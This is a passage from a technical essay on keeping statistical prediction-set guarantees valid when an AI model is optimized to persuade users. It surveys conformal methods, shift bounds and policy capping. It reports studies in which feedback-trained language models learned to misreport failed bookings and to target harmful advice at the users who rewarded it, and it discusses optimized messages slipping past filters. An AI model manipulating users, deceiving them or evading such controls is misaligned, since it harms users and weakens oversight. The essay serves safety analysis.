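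The bound does not cover an assistant that resends missed messages from the calibration data, because its messages depend on those data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, have a bound that does. Let Z be the whole sequence of n calibration conversations and the new one, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the new conversation and the i-th swapped. Then

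$$\text{coverage}\;\ge\;1-\alpha-\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{TV}(Z,Z^i).$$

This result doesn't assume anything about how the conversations depend on one another. However, its distances depend on the whole sequence, including the rule the AI used to pick its message, and engineers will rarely know these distances.

Coverage can fall by as much as the simple bound allows. The earlier assistant sent an emotional message in 10% of conversations, and its set missed every response to that message. If a new policy sends the message in half of conversations, the total variation distance is 0.4 and coverage falls from 90% to 50%, the lowest the bound allows. Choosing the strongest of 20 drafts brings coverage close to the bound. The distance is about 0.81, so the bound guarantees only 9% coverage. If the set misses only responses to messages with strength above 0.9, actual coverage is 12%.

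In other cases the bound is far too pessimistic. If the new assistant draws intensities uniformly between 0 and 2, half of its messages are outside the recorded range and the distance is 0.5. The bound guarantees 40% coverage, while the true coverage in the running example is about 64%.

Once the distance reaches 1 − α, the bound guarantees nothing. This can happen even when the new policy does not reduce coverage. An assistant that always sends a message of intensity exactly 0.5 has a total variation distance of 1 from the old policy, because the old policy had zero probability of sending exactly that intensity, yet coverage at 0.5 is still 90%. The same problem occurs with written messages. Small differences in wording accumulate over a long reply, so two language models can have a distance close to 1 even if users react to them identically.

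It is better to compare the two distributions of nonconformity scores, because a shift can affect coverage only through the scores. Barber and colleagues show that comparing scores is never worse than comparing the full data, and can be much better when the shift is in features the model ignores. For the assistant that always sends intensity 0.5, the scores have the same distribution as before, so the distance is zero.

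Coverage depends only on events of the form "the score is at most q", so we can tighten the bound further by considering only those events. The largest difference in probability over them is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound can guarantee 90% coverage but the total variation bound cannot, whatever α we choose.

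These refinements require the scores under the new policy, which engineers do not have before deployment. The distance between the messages is easier to calculate in advance if they have saved the message probabilities, but it is the version of the distance most likely to be close to 1.

### When optimization does no harm

Optimization reduces coverage only if it favours inputs, states or responses that the set covers badly. If the set misses only responses to messages above 0.9 and the assistant sends the gentlest of 20 drafts, coverage rises to almost 100%. Optimizing something unrelated to the model's errors, such as the spelling of messages, has little effect on coverage.

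In a second protein experiment, Fannjiang and colleagues designed proteins for the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. A parameter λ set how strongly the design favoured high predicted fitness. Raising λ from 1 to 2 gave fitter proteins with slightly smaller prediction sets on average, probably because measurements of very unfit proteins are especially noisy. At λ = 7, however, more than 17% of the designed proteins had infinitely large prediction sets, even with 10,000 calibration measurements. Coverage stayed near 90% throughout because the method reweighted the data and let the sets grow.

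It is hard to know in advance whether an assistant's optimization will favor messages with more predictable effects or less predictable ones. Persuasive messages could have more predictable effects than ordinary ones, but engineers can't tell from the average guarantee. They would need to measure coverage for the kinds of message the AI prefers.

### Evidence from persuasion and user feedback

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that AI can produce larger responses than human persuaders do. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Elite debaters moved attitudes by 8.3 points relative to a neutral conversation, and AI moved them 4.6 points more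 than the debaters did. In the fourth, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

The AI also averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A response set calibrated on human persuaders would therefore be applied to inputs unlike its calibration data as soon as an unrestricted AI replaced them.

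The less individual responses vary, the more coverage that set would lose. If they varied as little as in the running example, an extra 4.6 points would reduce coverage from 90% to 19%. If their standard deviation were 20 points, a 90% set would be much wider, and the same shift would reduce coverage only to about 89%. Hackenburg and colleagues compared average effects and did not test a response model or a prediction set, so their results do not show which case is more realistic.

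The AI's advantage over human persuaders varied with the starting state. It was 8.7 points among participants with fairly low initial agreement and 3.7 points among those with fairly high agreement, though this may partly reflect how much room each group had to move. The AI's effect also shrank over time, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later.

The experiments did not test several of the failures. The researchers told the AI to use a strategy that earlier work had found persuasive, so it was not learning from these participants which messages worked best. They did not test whether repeated conversations build on each other, and left that question for future work. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the donations were small.

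In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models, mainly Llama-3-8B, to get positive feedback from simulated users. The models almost always behaved well at first, but within a few rounds of training they learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage users' harmful plans. Calibration data recorded before the training would have contained hardly any messages like these.

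The study included no real users, so it shows how training can change an AI's inputs but not how people would respond to them. In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from context and gave the advice only to them. If a real assistant did this and treated everyone else as before, the total variation distance would be at most 0.02. Average coverage could not fall below 88%, even if the set missed every response from the targeted users.

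## Widening the set for a bounded shift

Engineers who cannot record responses under the policy they will deploy can instead assume that the deployed distribution lies within a chosen distance, the shift radius, of the calibration distribution. They then widen the set until it has the required coverage under every distribution within that radius. If the assumption is true, the coverage holds regardless of what the AI optimizes or whether it has seen the calibration data, but the radius is hard to justify.

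### Calibrating at a stricter level

A shift lowers coverage by at most the total variation distance, so a set with 95% coverage keeps at least 90% if the distance is at most 0.05. To tolerate a distance of τ, engineers therefore calibrate at α − τ instead of α. In the running example, τ = 0.05 gives the rank ⌈200 × 0.95⌉ = 190, so q is the 190th smallest of the 199 scores instead of the 180th. With the normally distributed errors from the previous section, q rises from about 3 points to 3.6. To be 95% confident in the particular set they compute, the engineers would use the 195th score.

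With only 199 scores, the set is unbounded for any τ above 0.095, because its threshold would have to be a 200th score. More data raises this limit, but only up to α. When τ ≥ α, the shift could use up the whole permitted miss probability, so only the unbounded set is guaranteed to stay within it.

This method can be far too cautious. The earlier assistant that drew intensities uniformly between 0 and 2 had a total variation distance of 0.5 from the old policy, so the method gives no finite set with 90% coverage, even though a radius of about 6.6 points would cover 90% of responses to that assistant. Total variation measures how much probability has moved but not how far, so the method has to allow for half of all responses landing anywhere.

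### Other f-divergences

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh brought this kind of adjustment to reachable sets in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*. Their version works for any f-divergence, a family of distances that compare two distributions through their likelihood ratio:

$$D_f(P_{\text{new}}\,\|\,P_{\text{old}})=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dP_{\text{new}}}{dP_{\text{old}}}\right)\right].$$

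Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Choosing f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives total variation, and f(z) = z log z gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

To find the right rank, suppose a set has coverage β under the old distribution. Its lowest possible coverage under any distribution within τ is

$$g(\beta)=\min\left\{z\in[0,1]:\ \beta f\!\left(\tfrac{z}{\beta}\right)+(1-\beta)f\!\left(\tfrac{1-z}{1-\beta}\right)\le\tau\right\}.$$

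The engineers look for the smallest β with g(β) ≥ 1 − α and calibrate for coverage β. For total variation, g(β) is β − τ, or zero if that is negative, which gives the rule above.

The KL radius can exceed α, but large radii need a lot of data. At α = 0.1, 199 scores allow a KL radius of up to about 0.21. A radius of 0.5 needs about 3,800 scores, and a radius of 1 needs about 570,000. If the new policy can send messages that the old policy never could, the KL divergence is infinite.

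The choice of divergence can decide whether there is a usable set. Suppose the assistant writes two drafts under the old policy and sends the more intense one. The total variation distance is 0.25, so no finite set has guaranteed 90% coverage. The KL divergence is about 0.19, which allows a finite set if q is the largest of the 199 errors. But a divergence leaves out most of what engineers may know about how the policy changed. If they know that the assistant picks from two drafts, they can use the exact calculation from the previous section, which requires only the 190th smallest error.

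Hashemi and colleagues tested the adjustment on a simulated quadcopter and a van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables. They calibrated on 10,000 trajectories, then increased the noise. The last two columns show how often the error on a new trajectory stayed within the threshold.

| System and increase in noise (standard deviation) | Assumed τ | Target coverage | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
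|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, 34% | 0.15 | 80% | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| Quadcopter, 48% | 0.25 | 70% | 49.6% | 80.5% |
| Oscillator, 38% | 0.225 | 77% | 55.7% | 95.9% |

All the adjusted thresholds met their targets, and none of the unadjusted ones did. For the oscillator, the adjusted threshold covered about 99.5% of trajectories before the shift and lost less than 4 points after it, although the bound allowed for a loss of 22.5. The unadjusted threshold lost about 21 points under the same shift. Subtracting τ assumes that all the probability moved by the shift leaves the set. This was nearly true for the unadjusted threshold but far from true for the adjusted one, which is larger.

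For the quadcopter, the final reachable sets contained all 10,000 test trajectories even without the adjustment, probably because enclosing the neural network's predictions had already made the sets larger than necessary. The oscillator is therefore the only system on which the adjustment changed whether the final set met its target. There, the adjustment raised the share of trajectories inside the set from 56.5% to 95.9%.

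### Limiting how far responses move

The 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance we would have to move the cases in one to turn it into the other. If every prediction error rises by one point, the distance between the old and new errors is 1.

Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, bound the miss rate under such a shift by first solving a harder problem. They surround each recorded case with a ball of radius R and count an adversarial miss if any point of the ball lies outside the set. The number of recorded cases with adversarial misses, plus those that touch the edge of the set in the fitting program, plays the role of s in the after-the-fact scenario bound. This gives an upper bound ε(s) on the adversarial miss rate with confidence 1−δ. If the deployed distribution is within a Wasserstein distance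 μ of the old one, then with the same confidence

$$\Pr_{\text{new}}(\text{miss})\le\varepsilon(s)+\frac{\mu}{R}.$$

The proof pairs each old case with a new one so that the average distance within a pair is at most μ. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction μ/R of the pairs are more than R apart. In all other pairs, if the new case is a miss, the ball of radius R around the old case contains a point outside the set, so the old case is an adversarial miss. If no case can move further than R, the term μ/R disappears.

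That last condition greatly affects the width of the set. The table applies the argument to the prediction errors in the running example, at α = 0.1 and ignoring sampling error.

| Assumption about the shift | Radius q |
|---|---|
| No shift | 3 |
| No error moves by more than 1 point | 4 |
| Errors move by at most 0.05 points on average | about 4.6 |
| Errors move by at most 1 point on average | about 15.6 |

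Limiting the average shift to 1 point still requires a much wider set, because the limit allows 10% of the errors to move by 10 points while the rest stay where they are. A better proof would not shrink the set much, since a shift of this size could make any set with a radius below about 13.8 miss its coverage target.

A larger R makes μ/R smaller but increases the number of adversarial misses, so Campi and colleagues suggest trying several values of R and dividing δ among them instead of fixing R in advance. In one example, they drew 500 random points from a disk of radius 1 and took the smallest convex shape containing them. For μ = 0.001, the best of 30 values of R gave an upper bound of 20.9% on the miss rate, with 99.9% confidence. The term μ/R contributed about 4 percentage points to that bound.

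They also used NASA data from a scale-model airliner that stalled repeatedly in nominally identical flights. They fitted a band for the aircraft's lift to 1,350 points from 12 flights, and let each point move within an ellipsoid based on typical differences between flights. Protecting the band against these movements made it 18% wider and lowered the upper bound on adversarial misses from 12% to 2.9%. On four new flights, the ordinary band missed 1.9% of points and the protected band missed 0.3%. The theory requires independent cases, but they describe the points as only "approximately independent". As with turns from the same user, the number of flights may matter more than the number of points.

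In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) extend the method to reachable sets over several time steps. They replace each recorded trajectory with several copies, shifted to the corners of a small box, and fit one set per time step. A penalty ρ controls how strongly the program avoids leaving trajectories outside the sets. A trajectory counts as a miss if it is outside the set at even one time step.

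They tested this on a simulated system with two state variables and a horizon of 25 steps. With 1,000 trajectories and shifts of up to 0.03 in each variable, the observed rate of adversarial misses was below the theoretical bound whether the sets were balls, ellipsoids or zonotopes. Zonotopes gave tighter sets but needed more trajectories for the same guarantee.

They then changed the distribution by raising the standard deviations of the starting states and disturbances by about 5% and moving their averages slightly. The Wasserstein distance, μ, was at most 0.0243. Misses again stayed below the bound in tests on 3,000 trajectories, but this is weak evidence if the bound is very loose. If R were 0.03, the size of the shifts in the first simulation, μ/R alone would be 0.81, so the theorem would allow the set to miss more than four in five trajectories. Reducing μ/R to 0.05 would take an R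 of about 0.49. The starting states in the first simulation were all within 0.6 of zero in each variable, so protecting against movements this large would make the sets much bigger. Pantazis and Chong acknowledge that the extra term can become large for bigger shifts unless engineers adjust R, and they plan to build the Wasserstein distance into the fitting program.

### Predicting the shifted environment

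If engineers can predict how the distribution will change, they can move the centre of the ball closer to the deployed distribution and use a smaller radius. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Environments Shift* for a vehicle among other moving agents. They assume that the agents' behaviour depends on something the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. A diffusion model, a type of generative model, learns how prediction errors depend on this quantity. When the vehicle observes a new value, the model generates synthetic errors for that value, and the planner calibrates on them.

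The synthetic errors will not have exactly the right distribution, so Rahaman and colleagues also widen the set. One distance they consider, the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, combines the previous two ideas by allowing a share of the errors to move anywhere and the rest to move by at most a fixed amount. If 5% of errors in the running example could move anywhere and the others by at most 1 point, their formula would set q to the 191st score plus 1 point.

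The method was tested in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other vehicles, using the vehicles' average sideways speed as the observed quantity. The test covered ten environments with increasingly different destinations. The diffusion model was trained on five of them, and the target was 90% coverage in all ten. Calibrating once on the original environment led to frequent collisions when the vehicle planned its whole path at the start. Using synthetic errors without widening still led to some safety violations. With widening, coverage reached the target in every environment and there were almost no collisions. Generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors kept each planning step under half a second.

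Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions when coverage was poor, because the vehicle could react to the others. A low collision rate is therefore not evidence that the sets had the promised coverage.

For an assistant, the observed quantity could be a setting for how forcefully it argues. Engineers could record conversations at several settings and generate errors for the settings in between. This would resemble the experiment, in which four of the five environments left out of training lay between ones the model had seen. But an assistant that has learned a new way to persuade people may not correspond to any setting. Rahaman and colleagues leave for future work the shifts that occur when other agents react to the vehicle's own behaviour. Those shifts matter most when an AI is trying to influence people.

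### Who can certify the radius

All these guarantees assume a known radius. Campi and colleagues assume that the user knows μ. Hashemi and colleagues chose τ first, then changed the noise by an amount that kept the distance below τ, which they checked using 300,000 trajectories. With an optimized assistant, training produces the policy first, and the engineers then have to find out how far its effects are from those in the calibration data.

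Engineers could estimate the distance from conversations under the new policy, but those conversations would usually be more useful as calibration data, since no radius would then be needed. Estimating a distance makes more sense when a few new conversations have to be combined with many old or synthetic ones, as in Rahaman and colleagues' method. Even then, the estimate applies only to the policy that produced the new conversations.

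Rahaman and colleagues say that nobody can know the shift without some prior knowledge, and that engineers could tune the radius by experience. Tuning it this way gives a safety margin, but the set's probability is no longer guaranteed. They also use the diffusion model's errors to derive an upper bound on the distance. They estimate one constant in that bound by taking the largest value among randomly sampled pairs of points, so the true constant could be larger.

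Past policies are a poor guide to the next one. Suppose the engineers have updated the assistant five times, and the distance was below 0.03 each time. Even if the sixth update were exchangeable with the first five, it would have a 1/6 chance of having the largest distance. The engineers would need 19 earlier updates to reduce that chance to 5%. Exchangeability is unlikely if the next update uses more training or a new objective. The models that Williams and colleagues trained changed their behaviour within a few rounds, so early distance measurements would have been misleading.

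This problem gets worse if the engineers train several assistants and deploy the most persuasive, because they may be choosing the one whose messages changed the most. A radius based on a typical candidate would then be too small.

### Distances between messages

Engineers can compute some distances before deployment by comparing messages instead of responses, but this is difficult for text because the distances can be large. Total variation is often close to 1 for long replies. KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a reply, so an average of 0.001 per token gives 0.3 for a reply of 300 tokens, which is above the limit of 0.21 for 199 scores. Distances also grow over the turns of a conversation. If the choice of each message can differ from the old policy by a total variation distance of 0.01, the distance over ten messages can reach about 0.096, which is also too large for a bounded set.

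A Wasserstein distance between messages requires a distance between two texts. Counting edits is a poor choice, because adding "not" is a small edit that can reverse a message, while a complete paraphrase may affect the reader in the same way as the original. Engineers could instead compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text, but these usually reflect similarity of meaning, and two messages with nearly the same meaning can differ in how persuasive they are. An optimizer that has to stay close to the old messages would favour small changes with large effects.

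To use a distance between messages, the engineers also need a sensitivity constant, which bounds how much the response can change per unit of that distance. They can do without the constant by comparing responses directly, since attitude scores already have a natural distance, but then they need responses to the new policy.

### Hard limits on the AI's inputs

The best reply to these objections is that engineers can sometimes restrict the AI so that the distance cannot exceed the radius, whatever the AI's objective. A car's engine limits its acceleration. An assistant has no comparable physical limit, but separate software can block some of its messages.

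Suppose the new assistant may only revise the old one's drafts, and a filter rejects any revision that changes the intensity by more than 0.2. Suppose also that the prediction error changes by at most 5 points per unit of intensity. Then no error can change by more than 1 point, so a radius of 4 restores the guarantee without the term μ/R. The engineers do not need to estimate the new policy or predict what it will learn.

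They still need two assumptions. The first is that the filter measures intensity correctly, even for messages the AI has optimized to get past it. The second is that the figure of 5 points is correct. This is a claim about people, so no limit on the AI can establish it, and it could become false if users changed how they respond.

To justify a radius, a restriction on the assistant has to limit either how far each message can differ from what the old policy would have sent or how often messages can differ at all. Engineers can build the second kind of limit into the policy. A list of permitted messages is not enough, because an assistant restricted to the original range of intensities, from 0 to 1, could still send only messages above 0.9, which would put it at a total variation distance of 0.9 from the old policy.

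## Reweighting the data and limiting the AI's policy

A shift radius describes a change of policy with one number, but engineers often know much more about the change. If they run the assistant themselves, they may be able to compute each message's probability under the old and new policies. They can then reweight the old conversations to match the new policy, or restrict the new policy until the old conversations are enough to evaluate it. Both methods assume that users still respond to each message as they did before.

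### Weighted conformal prediction

Ordinary conformal prediction counts every calibration conversation equally. Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and three co-authors introduced in 2019, gives a conversation more weight if the new policy is more likely to send its message. It has three steps:

1. Weight each calibration conversation by its message's likelihood ratio, new policy over old. Compute a weight for the new message in the same way.
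2. Divide each weight by the total of all the weights, including the new message's, so that the resulting shares add up to 1.
3. Sort the calibration errors from smallest to largest and add up their shares until the sum reaches 1 − α. The error at that point is q. If the sum never gets that far, the set is unbounded.

If the policy has not changed, all 200 shares are equal and q is the 180th smallest error, as before. Otherwise, each share is the probability that its conversation is the new one, if we know all 200 conversations but not their order. The new response is therefore still in the set with probability at least 1−α.

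Suppose the assistant in the running example used to draw intensities uniformly between 0 and 1, and now draws them uniformly between 0.8 and 1. The likelihood ratio is 5 for messages in the new range and 0 for all others. About 40 of the 199 calibration conversations have messages in that range. Each gets a share of 1/41, so q is the 37th smallest of the 40 errors. If the model predicts badly for strong messages, q grows.

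The other 159 conversations no longer count. The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(40\times5)^2}{40\times5^2}=40.$$

With 40 conversations, the standard deviation of true coverage across calibration samples is between 4 and 5 percentage points instead of about 2. To be 95% confident in the particular set they compute, the engineers would have to use the largest of the 40 errors. For 99% confidence they would need 44 conversations in the range.

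A policy can use the whole recorded range and still leave little usable data. For the assistant that sends the most intense of 20 drafts, the likelihood ratio at intensity u is 20u¹⁹, which reduces the 199 recorded messages to an effective sample size of about 19. A message of intensity 1 has a ratio of 20, so its set is bounded only if the recorded messages' ratios add up to at least 180. Their sum averages 199 but varies so much that about a third of calibration samples would give an unbounded set.

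### Overlap

The method requires overlap, meaning that the old policy could have sent every message that the new one might send. The old policy could not send messages with an intensity above 1, so if the new assistant sends one, the likelihood ratio is infinite and the set for that message is unbounded. If such messages are rare, the engineers can count them all as misses and aim for higher coverage on the other messages. If 2% of messages were above 1, they would need about 92% coverage on the others to reach 90% overall.

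Overlap can also fail for harmless changes. For example, the earlier assistant that always sends exactly 0.5 has no finite ratio either. The engineers could group messages between 0.45 and 0.55 and compare the probabilities of the groups, but they would have to assume that responses don't depend on which message in the group the user receives.

### When the AI has seen the calibration data

Under feedback covariate shift, the calibration data influence which message comes next, so a single likelihood ratio function is not enough. Fannjiang and colleagues correct for this by treating each recorded conversation in turn as if it were the new one. To weight conversation i, they consider the policy that would have resulted from the other 198 conversations plus the new one. The weight is the probability that this policy would have chosen message i, divided by the message's probability under the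 old policy.

The new response is part of the swapped data but is still unknown, so the calculation is repeated for each candidate response. The set contains every candidate whose error is at most its weighted quantile. This set contains the true response with probability at least 1−α if the old policy overlaps with every policy that any possible dataset could produce.

This takes a lot of computation. If attitudes can change by any whole number from −100 to 100, there are 201 candidate responses and 200 policies to train for each, or 40,200 in total. Fannjiang and colleagues show that 200 models are enough for ridge regression, a simple linear method, because its predictions change linearly with the candidate response. No comparable shortcut is available for a large language model. Keeping the calibration conversations out of its training process takes much less computation, and the ordinary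 weights then apply.

The overlap condition also excludes the earlier assistant that resends messages whose responses fell outside the set, because it chooses from a few exact intensities that each had zero probability under the old policy. If all the messages came from a fixed menu and the old policy sometimes sent each of them, the theorem would apply.

### Many rounds of feedback

An assistant that keeps learning adds new conversations to its data and chooses later messages in response to them. Prinster and colleagues showed in 2024 that weights with a coverage guarantee exist for any joint distribution that has a density. The weight of a conversation is the probability that it came last, given the whole collection but not its order. In general, computing this requires adding up the probabilities of every possible order, which is impossible even for 200 conversations.

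If the response law has not changed, the probabilities of the responses cancel, and so do those of the messages in the original data. The remaining calculation grows with the number of rounds. After five rounds that each add one conversation to the original 199, the exact calculation has about 200 × 201 × 202 × 203 × 204 terms, or 336 billion. Prinster and colleagues therefore use only the most recent rounds. Using the last two reduces the calculation to about 41,000 terms, but the theorem covers only the exact weights, not this approximation.

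The approximation worked well in simulations by Prinster and colleagues. They started a protein-design task with 32 training and 32 calibration measurements and ran ten rounds of design with a small neural network. Using the last three or four rounds kept coverage at or above the target throughout, while the ordinary and one-step methods fell below it. In another task, a model chose which data points to have labelled, and a three-round correction kept coverage on target for 70 steps. Some of the protein intervals were infinitely wide, but limiting how strongly the model could favour particular proteins kept them finite without losing coverage.

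### Conformal Policy Control

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) builds its method around limiting the AI's policy. It takes a definition of harm as given and adjusts the policy, whereas weighted conformal prediction adjusts the prediction set for a given policy.

It starts with a safe reference policy π₀, which might be the previous version of the assistant, and an optimized policy π₁ that nobody has tested. A loss between 0 and B measures the harm of each action. The reference policy is "safe" if its average loss is at most α, the user's risk tolerance. The method then caps the optimized policy at a multiple β of the reference policy:

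$$\pi^{(\beta)}(u\mid x)=\frac{\min\big(\pi_1(u\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(u\mid x)\big)}{\psi(\beta)},$$

where ψ(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A very small β gives back the reference policy and a very large one gives the optimized policy. If the reference policy could never send a message, its capped probability is also zero, so the capped assistant would send nothing above an intensity of 1.

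In the running example, let the loss be 1 if a response falls outside the set and 0 otherwise. Suppose the engineers have used separate conversations to build a wider set that misses only the responses to messages with intensity above 0.98. The miss rate is then 2% under the old policy and 33% for the assistant that sends the most intense of 20 drafts. If the engineers tolerate a 10% miss rate, they can set β to about 0.76. After rescaling by ψ, the capped assistant is at most five times as likely as the old one to send any message, so its miss rate is at most 5 × 2% = 10%. Its messages still have an average intensity of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for the old policy and 0.95 for the uncapped assistant.

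The capped policy needs no training because rejection sampling can produce its messages. The old assistant drafts a message, and a separate program computes the likelihood ratio of π₁ to π₀. If the ratio is at least β, the program sends the draft. If the ratio is lower, the program sends the draft with probability equal to the ratio divided by β, and requests another if it rejects the draft. In the example, this takes five drafts per message on average. The program could also use drafts from the optimized assistant and accept each with probability equal to the smaller of 1 and β divided by the ratio, which would take about 6.5 drafts per message. Neither version requires ψ, which would be very hard to compute for text.

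### Choosing the cap

Engineers do not know in advance which messages cause misses, so they could reweight the old conversations to estimate the risk of several candidate policies. Deploying the most aggressive policy that appears to meet the tolerance favours policies whose risk they happened to underestimate.

Suppose 20 candidates all have a true miss rate of 12%, and the engineers test each on a separate set of 199 conversations. Each candidate has about a 17% chance of showing a miss rate below 10%, but there is about a 98% chance that at least one will. Reweighting a single dataset would make the estimates depend on one another, but the bias towards underestimating risk would remain.

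Prinster and colleagues build the selection into the calibration. They try the values of β in increasing order. For each one, they reweight the recorded losses to match the capped policy and add a term for the next conversation, which gets the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight:

$$\hat R(\beta)=\sum_i \tilde w_i^{(\beta)}\,\ell_i+\tilde w_{\max}^{(\beta)}B.$$

The w̃ are shares that add up to 1. The search stops at the first β for which this estimate exceeds α and returns the previous β, so it cannot choose a more aggressive policy that appears safe by luck after a more cautious one has failed.

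If four of the 199 calibration responses in the example are misses, a policy that is up to five times as likely as the old one to send a message has an estimated risk of about 12%, including 2.5 percentage points from the next conversation. The search would stop when the largest ratio is about 4 instead of 5.

### What the theorem guarantees

The calibration corrects for most of the selection bias but not all of it, because the chosen β still depends on the data. The theorem measures this dependence with a number ε, the average relative change in β when one conversation in the calibration data is replaced by another. It states that

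$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]\le\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon.$$

The theorem assumes that the reference policy's true average loss is at most α, that losses lie between 0 and B, and that all the policies can take the same actions. The weights must be exact, and at least one β must pass the test. Users' states and responses must keep the same distributions. The engineers don't need to know which actions are harmful or how the optimized policy was trained.

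With α = 0.1 and B = 1, an ε of 0.05 would raise the limit from 10% to 14.5%. The running example is much less stable, because one recorded miss more or less changes β by a factor of about three. By a rough calculation, this makes ε at least 0.24. The theorem then guarantees only that the average miss rate is below about 32%, which is a very loose bound because the actual average is just under 10%.

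That average is over calibration samples. The engineers would deploy a policy with a miss rate above 10% in nearly half of those samples, and above 20% in about one in 11. The theorem has no confidence parameter δ to limit how often this happens. Prinster and colleagues contrast their method with Seldonian algorithms, which return a policy only if they can show with confidence 1−δ that it meets its constraints. The Seldonian guarantee protects better against the worst outcomes but is more conservative, and Seldonian algorithms cannot make an existing unsafe policy safe enough to use.

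The practical version of the method also departs from the theorem. Exact weights take too long to compute after several rounds of learning, so Prinster and colleagues treat the old data as if they came from a single mixture of the earlier policies. They also estimate the largest possible weight from a sample of drafts, which may not include the true maximum.

### Three experiments

The paper's first experiment tests a related method that chooses a threshold instead of a policy. The method removed claims with low confidence scores from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to about 4,850 medical questions. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. A stricter threshold can raise this share if it removes true claims faster than false ones, so the standard conformal method for controlling an average loss does not apply. At all 20 tolerances from 0.5% to 10%, the average share of false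 claims over 25 random splits stayed at or below the tolerance. The method kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives that can also control such a loss but are more cautious.

In the second experiment, a model chose which data points to learn from, and some choices violated an artificial constraint. The three datasets covered robot arms, aerofoil noise and medical spending. Each run began with 48 data points, about ten of them used for calibration, and the model then chose ten more. Policy control kept violations at the 20% target while prediction error fell. On some datasets, the error was lower than without control.

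The third experiment used a small language model with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for designing biological molecules. Without control, training the model to produce better sequences soon made over 80% of its sequences infeasible. With control, the infeasible share followed the chosen tolerance. The best results were also slightly better than without control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts, but only at tolerances above 60%, far from the 10% in the running example.

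In a further test on a two-dimensional optimization problem, the approach kept violations well below a tolerance of 40%, while a standard method exceeded that tolerance at all three of its settings.

### Using it for human responses

Prinster and colleagues include "the response falls outside the prediction set" among the losses their method can handle, but they did not test it on human attitudes, so the running example is an extrapolation. Engineers who tried it would have to fix the set before calibrating β, because computing the set from the calibration conversations would make the losses on those conversations depend on one another. The set's miss rate under the old policy would also have to be well below the tolerance. If both were 10%, the new policy could differ only slightly from the old one.

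The engineers could also skip the set and define the loss as, for example, an attitude change of more than 10 points. A guarantee about this loss limits how often such changes happen, while a guarantee about misses limits only how often the prediction is wrong.

### Where known probabilities stop helping

Neither repair can detect a change in how people respond. If users learned to resist emotional appeals while the assistant's policy stayed the same, every likelihood ratio would be 1 and reweighting would leave q unchanged. The calibration data would not show the change because they were recorded before it happened. Prinster and colleagues make the same point about changes in the contexts an AI encounters, which may require recalibration.

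The probabilities may be unavailable. The ratio 20u¹⁹ was easy to calculate because the running example reduces each message to one number with a known distribution. For real text, the probability that a given message is sent as the best of 20 drafts depends on how it ranks among everything else the model might have written. If the assistant reasons privately before replying, the reply's probability is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it. Engineers can estimate these ratios, but if the estimates contain errors, the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

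Long conversations make the ratios extreme. If the new policy favours strong messages only mildly, with density 2u instead of uniform, the effective sample size for one message is about 149 out of 199 conversations. For ten independently chosen messages, it falls to about 11 because the ratios multiply. A few conversations then have most of the weight.

Policy control also has to cap the ratio for each message separately, because the program can reject a message before the user sees it but cannot reject a whole conversation after the user has replied. The ratios multiply, so a cap of 1.5 per message allows a ratio of about 58 over ten messages. Keeping the whole conversation within 5 would require a cap of about 1.17 per message, which leaves the optimized assistant very little freedom.

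A reference policy can also be harmful itself. If the old assistant regularly persuaded users of something false, the calibration data contain those users' responses, and a 90% set will probably include them. An assistant that kept doing this would then cause no misses. Even if the loss measures harm directly, the guarantee allows as much average harm as the engineers will tolerate, and all of it could fall on a few users.

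A cap partly protects against the targeting that Williams and colleagues observed, in which only the simulated users who rewarded harmful advice received it. If the old assistant would give such a user harmful advice in one conversation in 1,000, and the new one is at most five times as likely to send that user any given message, the new one would give harmful advice in at most five conversations in 1,000. But ψ can differ between users, so a single β does not guarantee the same maximum ratio for everyone. The engineers would have to check the ratio for the users most at risk, and they may not know who those users are.

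## Recalibrating after each change of policy

Engineers can change the assistant's policy in small steps and collect new conversations after each step instead of reusing old ones. This becomes circular if the assistant uses the reachable set to choose its messages. A new set changes the policy, the new policy changes how users respond, and the new responses require another set.

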